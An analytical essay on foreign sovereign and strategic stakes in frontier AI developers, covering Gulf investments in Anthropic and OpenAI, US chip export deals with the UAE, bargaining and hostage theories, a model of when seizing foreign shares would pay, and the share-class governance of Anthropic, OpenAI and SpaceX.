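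In July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in an internal message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and wrote that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without that money. He admitted that the decision would enrich dictators, but wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

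Amodei also set out the case against his own decision. He wanted the investments to be "purely financial", so that the funds would gain no leverage, but he expected them to gain "some soft power" anyway because Anthropic would hope for more money. He worried that the largest sums might come only with other concessions. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which each AI company gained by moving closer to Gulf governments. OpenAI already had Emirati backing for a $500 billion data-centre project, and its chief executive had joined President Trump's tour of the Gulf that May, in which Anthropic took no part.

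The competitive argument has some merit. Refusing alone would have lost Anthropic the money without keeping Gulf governments out of AI, since OpenAI and xAI were willing to take it. But the same reasoning would justify almost any concession a competitor had already made, including the ones Amodei hoped to avoid.

Qatar's fund invested within two months, and Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led a round the following February. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI to prevent an era of "authoritarian AI". Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, pointed out that the paper did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. The omission is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of influence because Anthropic's policy work already focused on China, and in 2025 the company had defended strict limits on chip exports against objections from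 Nvidia and Microsoft, as The National noted.

### Votes and board seats

A government would have the most direct influence if it could choose directors or outvote other owners. This is the least convincing worry about the Gulf funds, because MGX's stake in Anthropic is too small to decide a vote on its own, and a company's charter can limit outside shareholders' power even when their stakes are larger.

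Hidden owners are harder to rule out. In February 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked the Pentagon about reports, based on court records, that Chinese investors had bought shares in SpaceX, a major military contractor. In their letter, Warren and Kim (2026) cited a network of middlemen selling the shares to Chinese buyers. But the Office of Senator Warren (2026) said there was no indication of whether the investors owned enough to influence how SpaceX was run. SpaceX has much less control over who buys its shares now that it is listed than it did as a private company.

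### Access to information

Investors in a private company often see its finances before the public does. According to Varghese, MGX's directors discussed revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, a month before Anthropic's listing. It is unclear whether they saw more than the press had already published. A fund with stakes in both companies could tell one about the other's plans, although MGX would gain little by helping one of its holdings if that hurt the other.

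Revenue figures have little military value. Critics worry more about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. None of the critics discussed here alleges that a developer has given weights or training methods to a Gulf fund, and an investor does not need them to judge a company's prospects.

Their concern comes from the record of G42, MGX's co-founder. Middle East Eye, citing the Financial Times, reported that American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to the Chinese company Huawei. Two sources told the Financial Times that China used it to improve its air-to-air missiles. The alleged transfer is a reason to be careful about what G42's partners can see, though it did not depend on owning shares in an American company. The UAE has since moved away from Chinese technology, but Representatives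 Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks complained in an August 2026 letter that the Commerce Department had offered no evidence of a complete break (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

### Dependence on the next cheque

Amodei's worry about soft power is more persuasive because investors can have this influence without votes or special rights. A company that spends more than it earns must keep raising money from investors, and it may avoid decisions that would annoy a likely investor. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing by mid-2026, according to Semafor. This influence is also hard to detect, since its main effect could be that a company never proposes something its investors would dislike.

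Anthropic depended on MGX for an estimated 3 to 7 percent of the roughly $228 billion it raised between September 2025 and November 2026. This assumes that MGX's stake was 1.5 to 2 percent and that $20 billion of the stake's value was gain, which would mean the fund had paid between $6 billion and $15 billion. MGX may have supplied a larger share of a single round. If it invested $6 billion in February 2026, it provided a fifth of that round.

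Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that winter gave its investors a reason to use whatever influence they had. The Pentagon opposed the company's positions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government moved to label it a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its business. Fortune (2026) interviewed six investors and found them divided. One, J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds, was disappointed that the argument had become public but respected Anthropic's positions. Divided investors are unlikely to push a company far in any direction, but this is only mildly reassuring about MGX, which could make a specific request in private.

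This channel of influence is weaker at Anthropic now that the company is listed and can raise money from the public. OpenAI is still private and relies more on a few very large investors, including MGX, so it has more reason to keep the fund happy.

### Deals for chips and data centres

Critics have the most evidence for a link between investment and access to American chips, though here the influence is over the US government. In May 2025 the US and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The White House announced that the UAE would fund American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and sources told Reuters that the UAE might receive 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*).

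The chips came slowly. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 for G42 in November 2025, reportedly only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026). If so, the United States was using chips to obtain investment, and each government had leverage over the other.

A Commerce Department rule then removed most of the barriers in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives its terms:

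- Emirati government agencies can import advanced AI chips without a licence.
- Two Emirati AI companies can do the same, but must apply for approval if they have not become American companies by April 6, 2027. Warren identifies G42 as one of the beneficiaries.
- The department "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE.

The promise to MGX is the clearest official connection between a shareholder in frontier developers and access to chips, but it does not establish that MGX received the promise because of its shares. The department cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in American industries, including AI, but did not mention Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. MGX also invests in data centres, so it has its own use for chips.

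Qatari and Saudi investors also own shares in frontier developers, but the rule upgraded neither country, which suggests that Emirati investors' shares mattered little. The UAE had also supported the United States in its war with Iran, and according to an article in Just Security, American officials probably wanted to reward this.

They object to the rule on security grounds. The department had used export licences to limit Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, and those limits lapse when no licence is needed. American officials will also have less power to protect model weights stored there. Iranian attacks have hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Iran has threatened the Stargate campus in the UAE.

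Warren objected that the UAE, unlike the other countries in its new category, belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate controls on weapons technology. Her letter to the commerce secretary (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration overruled its own staff. The Commerce Department says that the UAE enforces its own export controls and that an American export control officer works there. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had earlier defended chip sales to the UAE as a turning point in making American technology a "dominant standard" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

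### Why MGX worries critics most

Sheikh Tahnoon, MGX's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, is a brother of the country's president. He also chairs G42 and a sovereign wealth fund, and he met Trump at the White House when the UAE announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American company that receives a request from him may not know whether he is acting as an investor or as a government official. MGX's stakes in three rival developers add to the pressure on each of them, because each knows that MGX could put its next investment into a competitor.

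Sheikh Tahnoon also has a financial connection to the president's family. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) recounts a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report that a firm associated with him had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. His representatives signed the deal four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025.

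House Oversight Democrats (2026) set out the reported details in a letter to the Commerce Department's acting inspector general. About $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated with Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Two G42 executives who also sat on MGX's board took two of World Liberty's five board seats. Separately, MGX used World Liberty's digital dollars to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a currency can earn interest on the money backing it, which would come to $80 million a year at 4 percent.

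World Liberty confirmed the investment, but its spokesperson called any link to chip policy "100% false", according to Fortune (2026). The White House said there was no conflict of interest because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Trump said "I don't know about it" when reporters asked (Bloomberg, *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake*, 2026).

The House Democrats asked the inspector general to find out whether the stake had influenced chip approvals. Representative Ro Khanna requested documents from World Liberty. The Block's headline, *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal*, overstates this, because the request came from one senior Democrat, not the House. In June five senior Democratic senators asked Republican committee chairs to hold hearings, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey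 Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified that he had not discussed the UAE restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family. He did not answer when asked whether the commerce secretary had.

The timing justifies an investigation, but it does not prove an exchange of favours, especially since the war gave the administration another reason to help the UAE. The allegations also concern shares in a cryptocurrency company, so if they are true, limiting foreign ownership of AI developers would not have prevented the problem. Warren's own legislative proposals reflect this, since the three bills listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) deal with chips, not with who owns AI companies.

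### The case for accepting passive money

Defenders of these investments can reply that a small, passive stake from a friendly state brings in capital with little risk. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and Singapore and Japan are also close partners. MGX has said its money supports Anthropic's computing capacity and safety research. If an investment threatened security, the US government could review it through CFIUS, its committee on foreign investment.

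This reply is convincing for GIC, which has no reported chip deal connected to its Anthropic shares. It is weaker for MGX, because the fund's chairman has lobbied for chips and the Commerce Department has promised the fund favourable treatment. A friendly government can also change its policy while its fund keeps the shares.

The investment agreements would settle part of the disagreement. If they give a government fund technical information or a promise of data centres, its stake is more than passive. Evidence that a developer had dropped a safety rule or changed its position on exports after a fund objected would support Amodei's worry about soft power. On chips, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks have asked for the records behind the July rule. If officials counted MGX's shares in American AI developers in its favour, the shares gave it influence in Washington. If the records mention only the war,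 data centres and other investments, critics' objections would be better directed at the chip deals than at the shares.

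## The case that foreign stakes last only while the home state finds it useful

Foreign shareholders may be weaker than their critics fear. A fund has influence while a developer or the US government hopes it will invest more, but the money it has already invested gives it no such influence. After investing, the fund depends on the United States to keep respecting its ownership rights, and sceptics expect the United States to do so only while it finds this useful. Their argument draws on older theories about foreign-owned mines, wars between rising and declining states, and the exchange of hostages.

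### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign investor's bargaining position weakens after it invests. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls this the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments. In a separate article, Eden places the idea in natural-resource industries. Before a company invests in a copper mine, for example, it can ask for low taxes, because the government wants its money and skills and the company could go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it. The government can then raise taxes or add conditions, and the company will tolerate a lot before it abandons the mine.

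A fund that buys new shares in an AI developer is in a similar position. When GIC invested in Anthropic, Anthropic received the money and could spend it on chips and staff. GIC can sell its shares, but it cannot demand the money back. Its position should weaken faster than the mining company's, because a mine may still need the company's engineers, while an AI developer can replace one fund's money with another's.

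Vernon's theory predicts that suppliers' shares are safer than a fund's, because the United States will keep needing new chips from TSMC and new memory from Samsung and SK hynix. But this protection comes from the suppliers' factories, and they would have it even if they owned no shares.

Foreign holders can sell a listed share more easily than a mine. An American buyer who faces no risk of seizure should pay close to the full price, so a fund that sees trouble coming can sell and keep its gains so far. But it gives up the later profits, which are what a lasting claim on AI rents would consist of.

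### Promises and sudden shifts in power

Vernon's theory explains why a government might worsen the terms. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why a promise not to do so can be hard to believe, even between governments that understand each other perfectly. Fearon asked why states fight when a negotiated division would spare them both the losses of war. One reason is that a rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises once it is stronger and able to demand more. The declining state may attack first, even if it expects no attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later.

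*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalises this. Suppose two countries divide $100 billion a year for two years, and a war would destroy a tenth of the money and give the winner the rest. One country is declining, with a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year but only 10 percent next year. If it fights now, it can expect $63 billion a year, or $126 billion in total. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole $100 billion this year, and will leave it no more than $19 billion next year because the rival could then expect $81 billion from a war. That adds up to $119 billion, so the declining country fights now.

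A slower shift in power allows peace. If the declining country still had a 30 percent chance of winning next year, its rival could credibly leave it up to $37 billion, and a deal worth up to $137 billion would be available. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could secure on its own.

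Unlike the states Fearon describes, foreign shareholders have courts that can enforce a promise. But these courts belong to the country that made the promise, and how far they would protect a foreign fund depends on the law. Powell also applies the theory within countries, and gives "the inability of one Congress to bind another" as a reason promises fail. This is a problem for Bostrom's proposal that the United States write its pledges to investors into law, since a later Congress could repeal them.

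The theory predicts that foreign shares in AI developers are safer if progress is gradual than if it comes in a sudden jump. The United States might promise foreigners a tenth of a developer's profits while it needs them as partners, then stop needing them after a single breakthrough. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. Shares could reduce that risk only if a rival state expected the United States to honour them after the jump, when it would have the least need to.

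Fearon describes a remedy in which a rising state gives away some of its new strength so that others have less reason to attack it, as European powers did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. Bostrom's idea of placing data centres and model weights abroad would work similarly.

### Who holds the hostage

Two sides can use hostages to enforce an agreement when no outside authority can. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the previous one left. The United States would then never launch a surprise nuclear attack on Russia. Schelling thought hostages worth considering even when only one side could give them, but a one-sided exchange restrains only the giver, so American children in Russia would not deter a Russian attack on the United States.

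The United States could freeze or seize a Gulf fund's shares, so the shares give it some security about how the fund's government behaves, without giving that government any security about US behavior.

The economists Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber have made the same argument about whole countries. In *The US Current Account Deficit and Economic Development*, they treat poorer countries' claims on the United States as collateral for foreign investment in those countries. If China seized American-owned factories, for example, the United States could refuse to repay the bonds China holds. In *Rebalancing the Global Economy*, the three economists calculate that investors would have required about 90 percent of China's 2006 reserves as collateral for direct investment there.

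The Emirati deals fit this pattern. If Abu Dhabi seized American companies' data centres in the UAE, Washington could freeze MGX's shares in Anthropic, so the shares help protect American property in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's own protection comes from the data centres being on its territory, and it would keep that protection even if MGX sold every share.

Shares also make a poor hostage from the giver's point of view. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes such commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship. A hostage does this best when it matters a great deal to the giver and very little to the holder, because the holder then has no reason to keep it. A king's daughter therefore makes a better hostage than a chest of gold. Anthropic shares are more like the gold, because the US government could sell them or collect the dividends. The more valuable the shares become,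 the more the US might prefer to keep them, even if the fund's government has behaved well.

They may not restrain the giver much either. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how the English nobleman John Marshal gave King Stephen his son William as a hostage, then broke their agreement. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen spared the boy. Qatar might be similarly unmoved by a threat to its Anthropic stake, since a 1 percent holding would be worth about $15 billion at the offer price, or about 3 percent of its $524 billion fund.

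### When seizure would pay

As an AI company grows, the American government's calculation about seizing foreign shares could change. Suppose foreigners own 10 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The government would gain $150 billion by taking their shares without payment, but if retaliation and lost trust would cost the United States $400 billion, it does better to leave the shares alone. If the company grows to $20 trillion, the same stake is worth $2 trillion, and the government refrains only if the cost of seizure has also risen above that amount.

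In general, seizure pays when

*s* × (1 − *k*) × *V* > *C*

where *s* is the share that foreigners own, *k* is the fraction of its value that the government pays in compensation, *V* is the value of the company and *C* is the cost of the seizure. With the starting assumptions, the break-even value is $4 trillion, less than three times Anthropic's valuation at its offering. If foreigners owned only 5 percent, it would be $8 trillion.

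The cost of a seizure could rise with the company's value, because engineers might resign and foreign customters might leave, and both losses would be larger at a larger company. If the seizure destroys 4 percent of the company's value on top of the $400 billion, the break-even value rises to about $6.7 trillion. If it destroys 8 percent, the break-even value is $20 trillion. At 10 percent or more, an uncompensated seizure never pays, because the damage is at least as large as the gain.

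All the costs in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumptions | Company's value | Gain | Cost | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners own 10%, no compensation | $1.5 trillion | $150 billion | $400 billion | No |
| The same, but a larger company | $20 trillion | $2 trillion | $400 billion | Yes |
| Government pays half the value | $20 trillion | $1 trillion | $400 billion | Yes |
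| Seizure also destroys 4% of the company | $20 trillion | $2 trillion | $1.2 trillion | Yes |
| Seizure also destroys 10% of the company | $20 trillion | $2 trillion | $2.4 trillion | No |
| Government takes only one country's 2% | $20 trillion | $400 billion | $50 billion | Yes |

The last row is the most worrying for a Gulf fund. Other investors might see the seizure of one country's shares as punishment for something that country did, and feel fairly safe themselves. If that kept the cost to $50 billion, the home state would profit from the seizure once the company was worth $2.5 trillion, well before it would profit from seizing all foreign-held shares.

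Even full compensation might not preserve a claim on AI rents. Suppose officials learn of a breakthrough before the market does and buy out foreign holders' 10% stake at the current market price of $150 billion. If the company is soon worth $20 trillion, the government has gained $1.85 trillion despite paying the full market price. The foreign holders keep their earlier gains but lose the large profits that made the shares worth holding as insurance.

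The model treats the United States as a single calculating actor, which it is not. A president might want the money now and leave the consequences to a successor. But many officials and judges would refuse to seize an ally's property however much it was worth, and a tax might raise much of the same money with less damage.

### What might hold the government back

Developers still need a great deal of outside capital, and Bostrom points out that fewer private investors can supply it as the amounts reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Repeated funding rounds also give a government that wants foreigners to invest next year a reason to respect the shares they bought this year. Schelling argues that people can trust each other when cheating once would lose them a long series of future deals, and that they can create such a series by splitting one large transaction into many small ones.

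Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, 47 times its level in early 2025, and that the company was on course for its first profitable quarter, although its profits were still fragile. A developer whose revenue kept growing at close to that rate could soon pay for its own data centres without outside investors. A breakthrough might instead make it worth building far more data centres, which would prolong the need for outside money. But that money need not be foreign. MGX supplied only a small part of what Anthropic has raised, and American investors could probably have supplied it instead.

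Investors' fear that seizure would spread to other investments is a stronger restraint. The US government owes investors roughly $30 trillion. If they lost confidence and demanded an extra half a percentage point of interest, the added cost would eventually reach $150 billion a year. Fourteen years at that rate would exceed the $2 trillion gain in the model. Developers could also lose foreign customers. Quartz warns that even a sizeable government stake in OpenAI or Anthropic might lead allies to distrust American AI, as the United States came to distrust Huawei.

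How much a seizure frightened other foreign investors would depend on the reason for it. After the United States and its allies froze Russia's reserves in 2022, *US Sanctions Reinforce the Dollar's Dominance* (Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber, 2022) argued that the sanctions had strengthened one motive for holding dollars, because showing that the United States would punish misbehaviour made dollar reserves better collateral. That reasoning would not apply if the United States took Singapore's shares because they had become valuable. It might apply to a Gulf fund's shares if the fund's government had passed chips to China, or if American officials could persuade others that it had.

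This restraint would weaken after a sudden jump, but probably not disappear. Investors might accept the risk of seizure if American AI offered by far the best returns, and a government with booming tax revenue could borrow less. But officials who thought rivals might catch up within a few years would still have good reason to protect the country's credit.

American shareholders are the remaining obstacle, but a weak one if the government takes only foreign shares. A jump in the value of their shares would make them richer and more influential, but they would also gain more by staying quiet. Their best reason to object would be fear of losing their own shares next.

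### Forecasts of a government takeover

That fear has grown more reasonable since 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that the US government would take charge of AGI development around 2027 or 2028, mainly because of competition with China and the need for security. Nothing like this had happened by December 2026, but the forecast dates had not yet passed.

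Washington has relied on pressure and deals instead. Early in 2026 Anthropic became the first American AI company the Pentagon labelled a supply-chain risk, according to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026). The government has also acquired shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that it often demanded the equity in return for federal money that originally carried no such condition. This is a mild form of Vernon's pattern, applied to American companies. OpenAI has gone further and offered the government a 5 percent stake, according to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

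Calls for a full takeover now come from outside the government. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose nationalization only if investors turn the companies down, which Anthropic's successful offering has made less likely in its case. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take them over regardless of how the markets respond. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), opposes bailing out the present owners and suggests giving them "$20 and bus fare". Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives in June that supporters of nationalization had the momentum.

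Nationalization faces opposition on the right. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against it that same month, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, also warns against it. Both sides argue mostly about safety, jobs and who should benefit from AI, and pay little attention to foreign owners. A takeover on those grounds would take American investors' shares too, so foreign funds would have powerful allies in Congress and the courts.

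## Whether the shares give foreign holders a say in the company

No foreign fund can choose directors at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, because a trust, a nonprofit and a founder, respectively, choose most of the board. Being able to choose directors would give a fund some protection that didn't depend on Congress or the courts. Foreign holders' influence comes mainly from money they have not yet paid.

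### Anthropic's five classes of stock

The registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 divides the company's common stock into five classes, only two of which have a claim on profits.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Economic claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
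| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of three of the seven directors. The Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of that vote, so a fund with 2 percent of them has 1.0 percent of the vote.

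Owning 2 percent of the whole company gives slightly more voting power, because much of the stock has no vote. Amazon and Google hold 28 percent of Anthropic in Class N shares. The company has put about 5 percent more into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and the other buyers in November's private sale got about 1 percent. That leaves Class A with at most two-thirds of the stock, so 2 percent of the company is about 3 percent of Class A and 1.5 percent of the general vote. If MGX and GIC hold Class A shares, MGX has between 1.1 and 1.5 percent of the vote and GIC has about 0.75 percent.

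The founders have much more voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together add roughly 7 percentage points to the 50.1 percent from Class F. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A shareholders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote.

Outside shareholders' votes would count for more if the founders disagreed. When most founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, so a holder of 2 percent of Class A would control 2 percent of the total vote. The share also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace them all at once.

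Even then they would choose only a minority of the board. The trust elects four directors through its Class T share, which has no expiry date, and the existing trustees choose new trustees. A foreign government would probably find the trustees hard to win over. Anthropic set up the trust so that they would have no financial interest in the company. Of the four current trustees, Richard Fontaine also runs an American national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

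Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This limit on the trust's power does not help foreign funds. Class F and Class T carry no right to profits, so a government could also take control of the company by seizing those two shares while leaving every foreign holder's economic claim formally intact.

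Investors had slightly more say before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong, reports that holders of voting preferred stock, which Anthropic had sold to investors, elected one of the seven directors. Under an earlier version of the charter, certain decisions needed approval from either that director or 61 percent of the board. The listing made investors' shares much easier to sell but took away the only board seat that they could fill, and they now vote in elections that the founders control.

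Under Delaware law, foreign shareholders can still sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public mission. In a listed company they need at least 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so GIC qualifies easily with $15 billion. Winning would be much harder, because the directors generally need only show that they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

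### OpenAI and SpaceX

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company and can remove them. It stayed in control after the reorganisation of October 2025, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) notes. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the foundation did at the time, but its shares did not let it choose a director, and neither does SoftBank's 13 percent stake. As a condition of approving the reorganisation, Delaware's attorney general required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

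SoftBank has invested far more than any other foreign holder of a frontier developer, yet it has less formal say over who runs OpenAI than the owner of a few shares in an ordinary listed company has over who runs that company.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX through Class B shares with ten votes each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his voting power after the June offering at 82.4 percent, including 81.1 percentage points from Class B shares. Class B must therefore make up at least 30 percent of all SpaceX shares, so a Class A share has at most 27 percent of the voting weight it would have if every share had one vote. Humain's 0.24 percent stake, if it is in Class A, carries less than 0.07 percent of the vote.

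Class B holders, voting separately, also elect 51 percent of the directors, so Musk could lose his majority of the total vote and still choose most of the board, as long as he kept most of the Class B votes. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to this in a letter to the company, arguing that voting rights should match economic ownership (CII, 2026).

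Large American investors could not change these terms. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and two New York officials criticised about half a dozen of SpaceX's governance rules based on press reports, before the company published them. Fortune (2026) found all of those rules in the registration statement. Refusing to buy is usually an outsider's best bargaining position, but SpaceX had plenty of other buyers.

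SpaceX restricted who could buy shares in the offering. *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Chinese investors were among those excluded as some American AI companies went public. The reported restriction was aimed at China, so it would not have affected Gulf or Singaporean funds.

### Conditions on new money

A foreign investor can influence a developer without votes by placing conditions on its funding. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its reorganisation by the end of the year. OpenAI completed it in October. Investors in an earlier round, including MGX, could ask for their money back if the company did not reorganise within two years.

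OpenAI's management also wanted the reorganisation, so these conditions do not show that investors forced it on the company. But the conditions meant that OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if the talks dragged on, and two state attorneys general were still deciding what to allow.

Anthropic is less exposed to such conditions for now. It had about $131 billion on hand before its offering, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep another $117 billion from the November sales. Its contractual commitments for the twelve months from the end of September are $70.7 billion. At that rate the money would last three and a half years, even without any income. But the company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over a longer period, almost all of it on computing, and it will need investors again if revenue falls short.

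Selling existing shares is a weaker threat than withholding new money, because the company loses no cash when one investor sells to another. *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) found that a company's share price fell by about 1.4 percent on average around the announcement that a sovereign fund was selling. A fall of that size from Anthropic's offer price would be $21 billion. Employees paid in stock would notice, and the company would have to issue slightly more shares to raise the same amount. The fund would also get less for any shares it had left to sell, so it would have to care a great deal about the dispute to start selling.

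Listing also reduced large investors' information advantage. A listed company that tells one shareholder something important must generally tell the public as well, unless the shareholder has agreed to keep it confidential. GIC should now learn Anthropic's quarterly revenue at about the same time as small shareholders do. Suppliers are better informed than either, since they have to know how much computing capacity the company plans to buy.

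### Supply contracts

Anthropic's contracts with its American suppliers show that a contract can give its holder much more than a share can. Broadcom, one of the buyers in November's private sale, has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash for the rent on its chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. Notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13 percent. Over three years, $1 billion of rent would grow to $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one.

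Google can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, and AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. The cloud companies also control a route to customers. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplaces bill customers, take a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These arrangements don't depend on the suppliers' Class N shares, which have almost no votes.

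Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. There is a documented case of supplier pressure at OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing and offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

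The employees probably mattered more than Microsoft, but their threat to leave was believable partly because Microsoft had jobs and computers ready for them. The board had complete legal control, but it could not make its decision last. No Gulf fund could have made the same offer in 2023, though one that owned enough data centres might come closer.

Of the foreign holders, the Asian chipmakers have the most influence of this kind. TSMC's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, but Anthropic could not easily replace TSMC's chips. However, most of those chips reach Anthropic through companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom, so TSMC could not easily cut off one developer without harming its own best customers. Samsung and SK hynix could favour other buyers while memory is scarce. There is no public evidence that any of the three has used its position to change a developer's policy.

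### How sovereign funds behave as shareholders

Sovereign funds sometimes use their votes. In 2012 Qatar's fund owned about 12 percent of the mining company Xstrata, which its rival Glencore wanted to buy. Glencore offered 2.8 of its own shares for each Xstrata share, and Qatar publicly demanded 3.25. Glencore could not vote its own Xstrata stake on the deal, so holders of about 16.5 percent of Xstrata could block it. Qatar alone held most of that percentage, and Glencore raised its offer to 3.05.

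Tesla, Musk's car company, has no special class of founder's shares, so the vote of Norway's fund counted in full there. The fund owned about 1.1 percent, close to GIC's share of Anthropic, and voted in November 2025 against a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. The package passed with more than 75 percent of the votes cast.

These were ordinary shareholder disputes about price and pay. Critics of Gulf investment worry more that a fund will serve its government's interests at the company's expense. Three studies are relevant to this concern.

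Dewenter, Han and Malatesta studied 227 purchases and 47 sales by sovereign funds. Share prices rose by about 1.5 percent on average when a fund bought. The relation between the size of the purchase and the price rise was nonlinear, which fits the view that a fund can exploit the company but also brings benefits, such as closer monitoring of managers and help with lobbying. In slightly over half of the companies, they found at least one later event that suggested monitoring or influence by the fund. Such events can be mild, so this does not mean that funds dictated policy at half of the companies.

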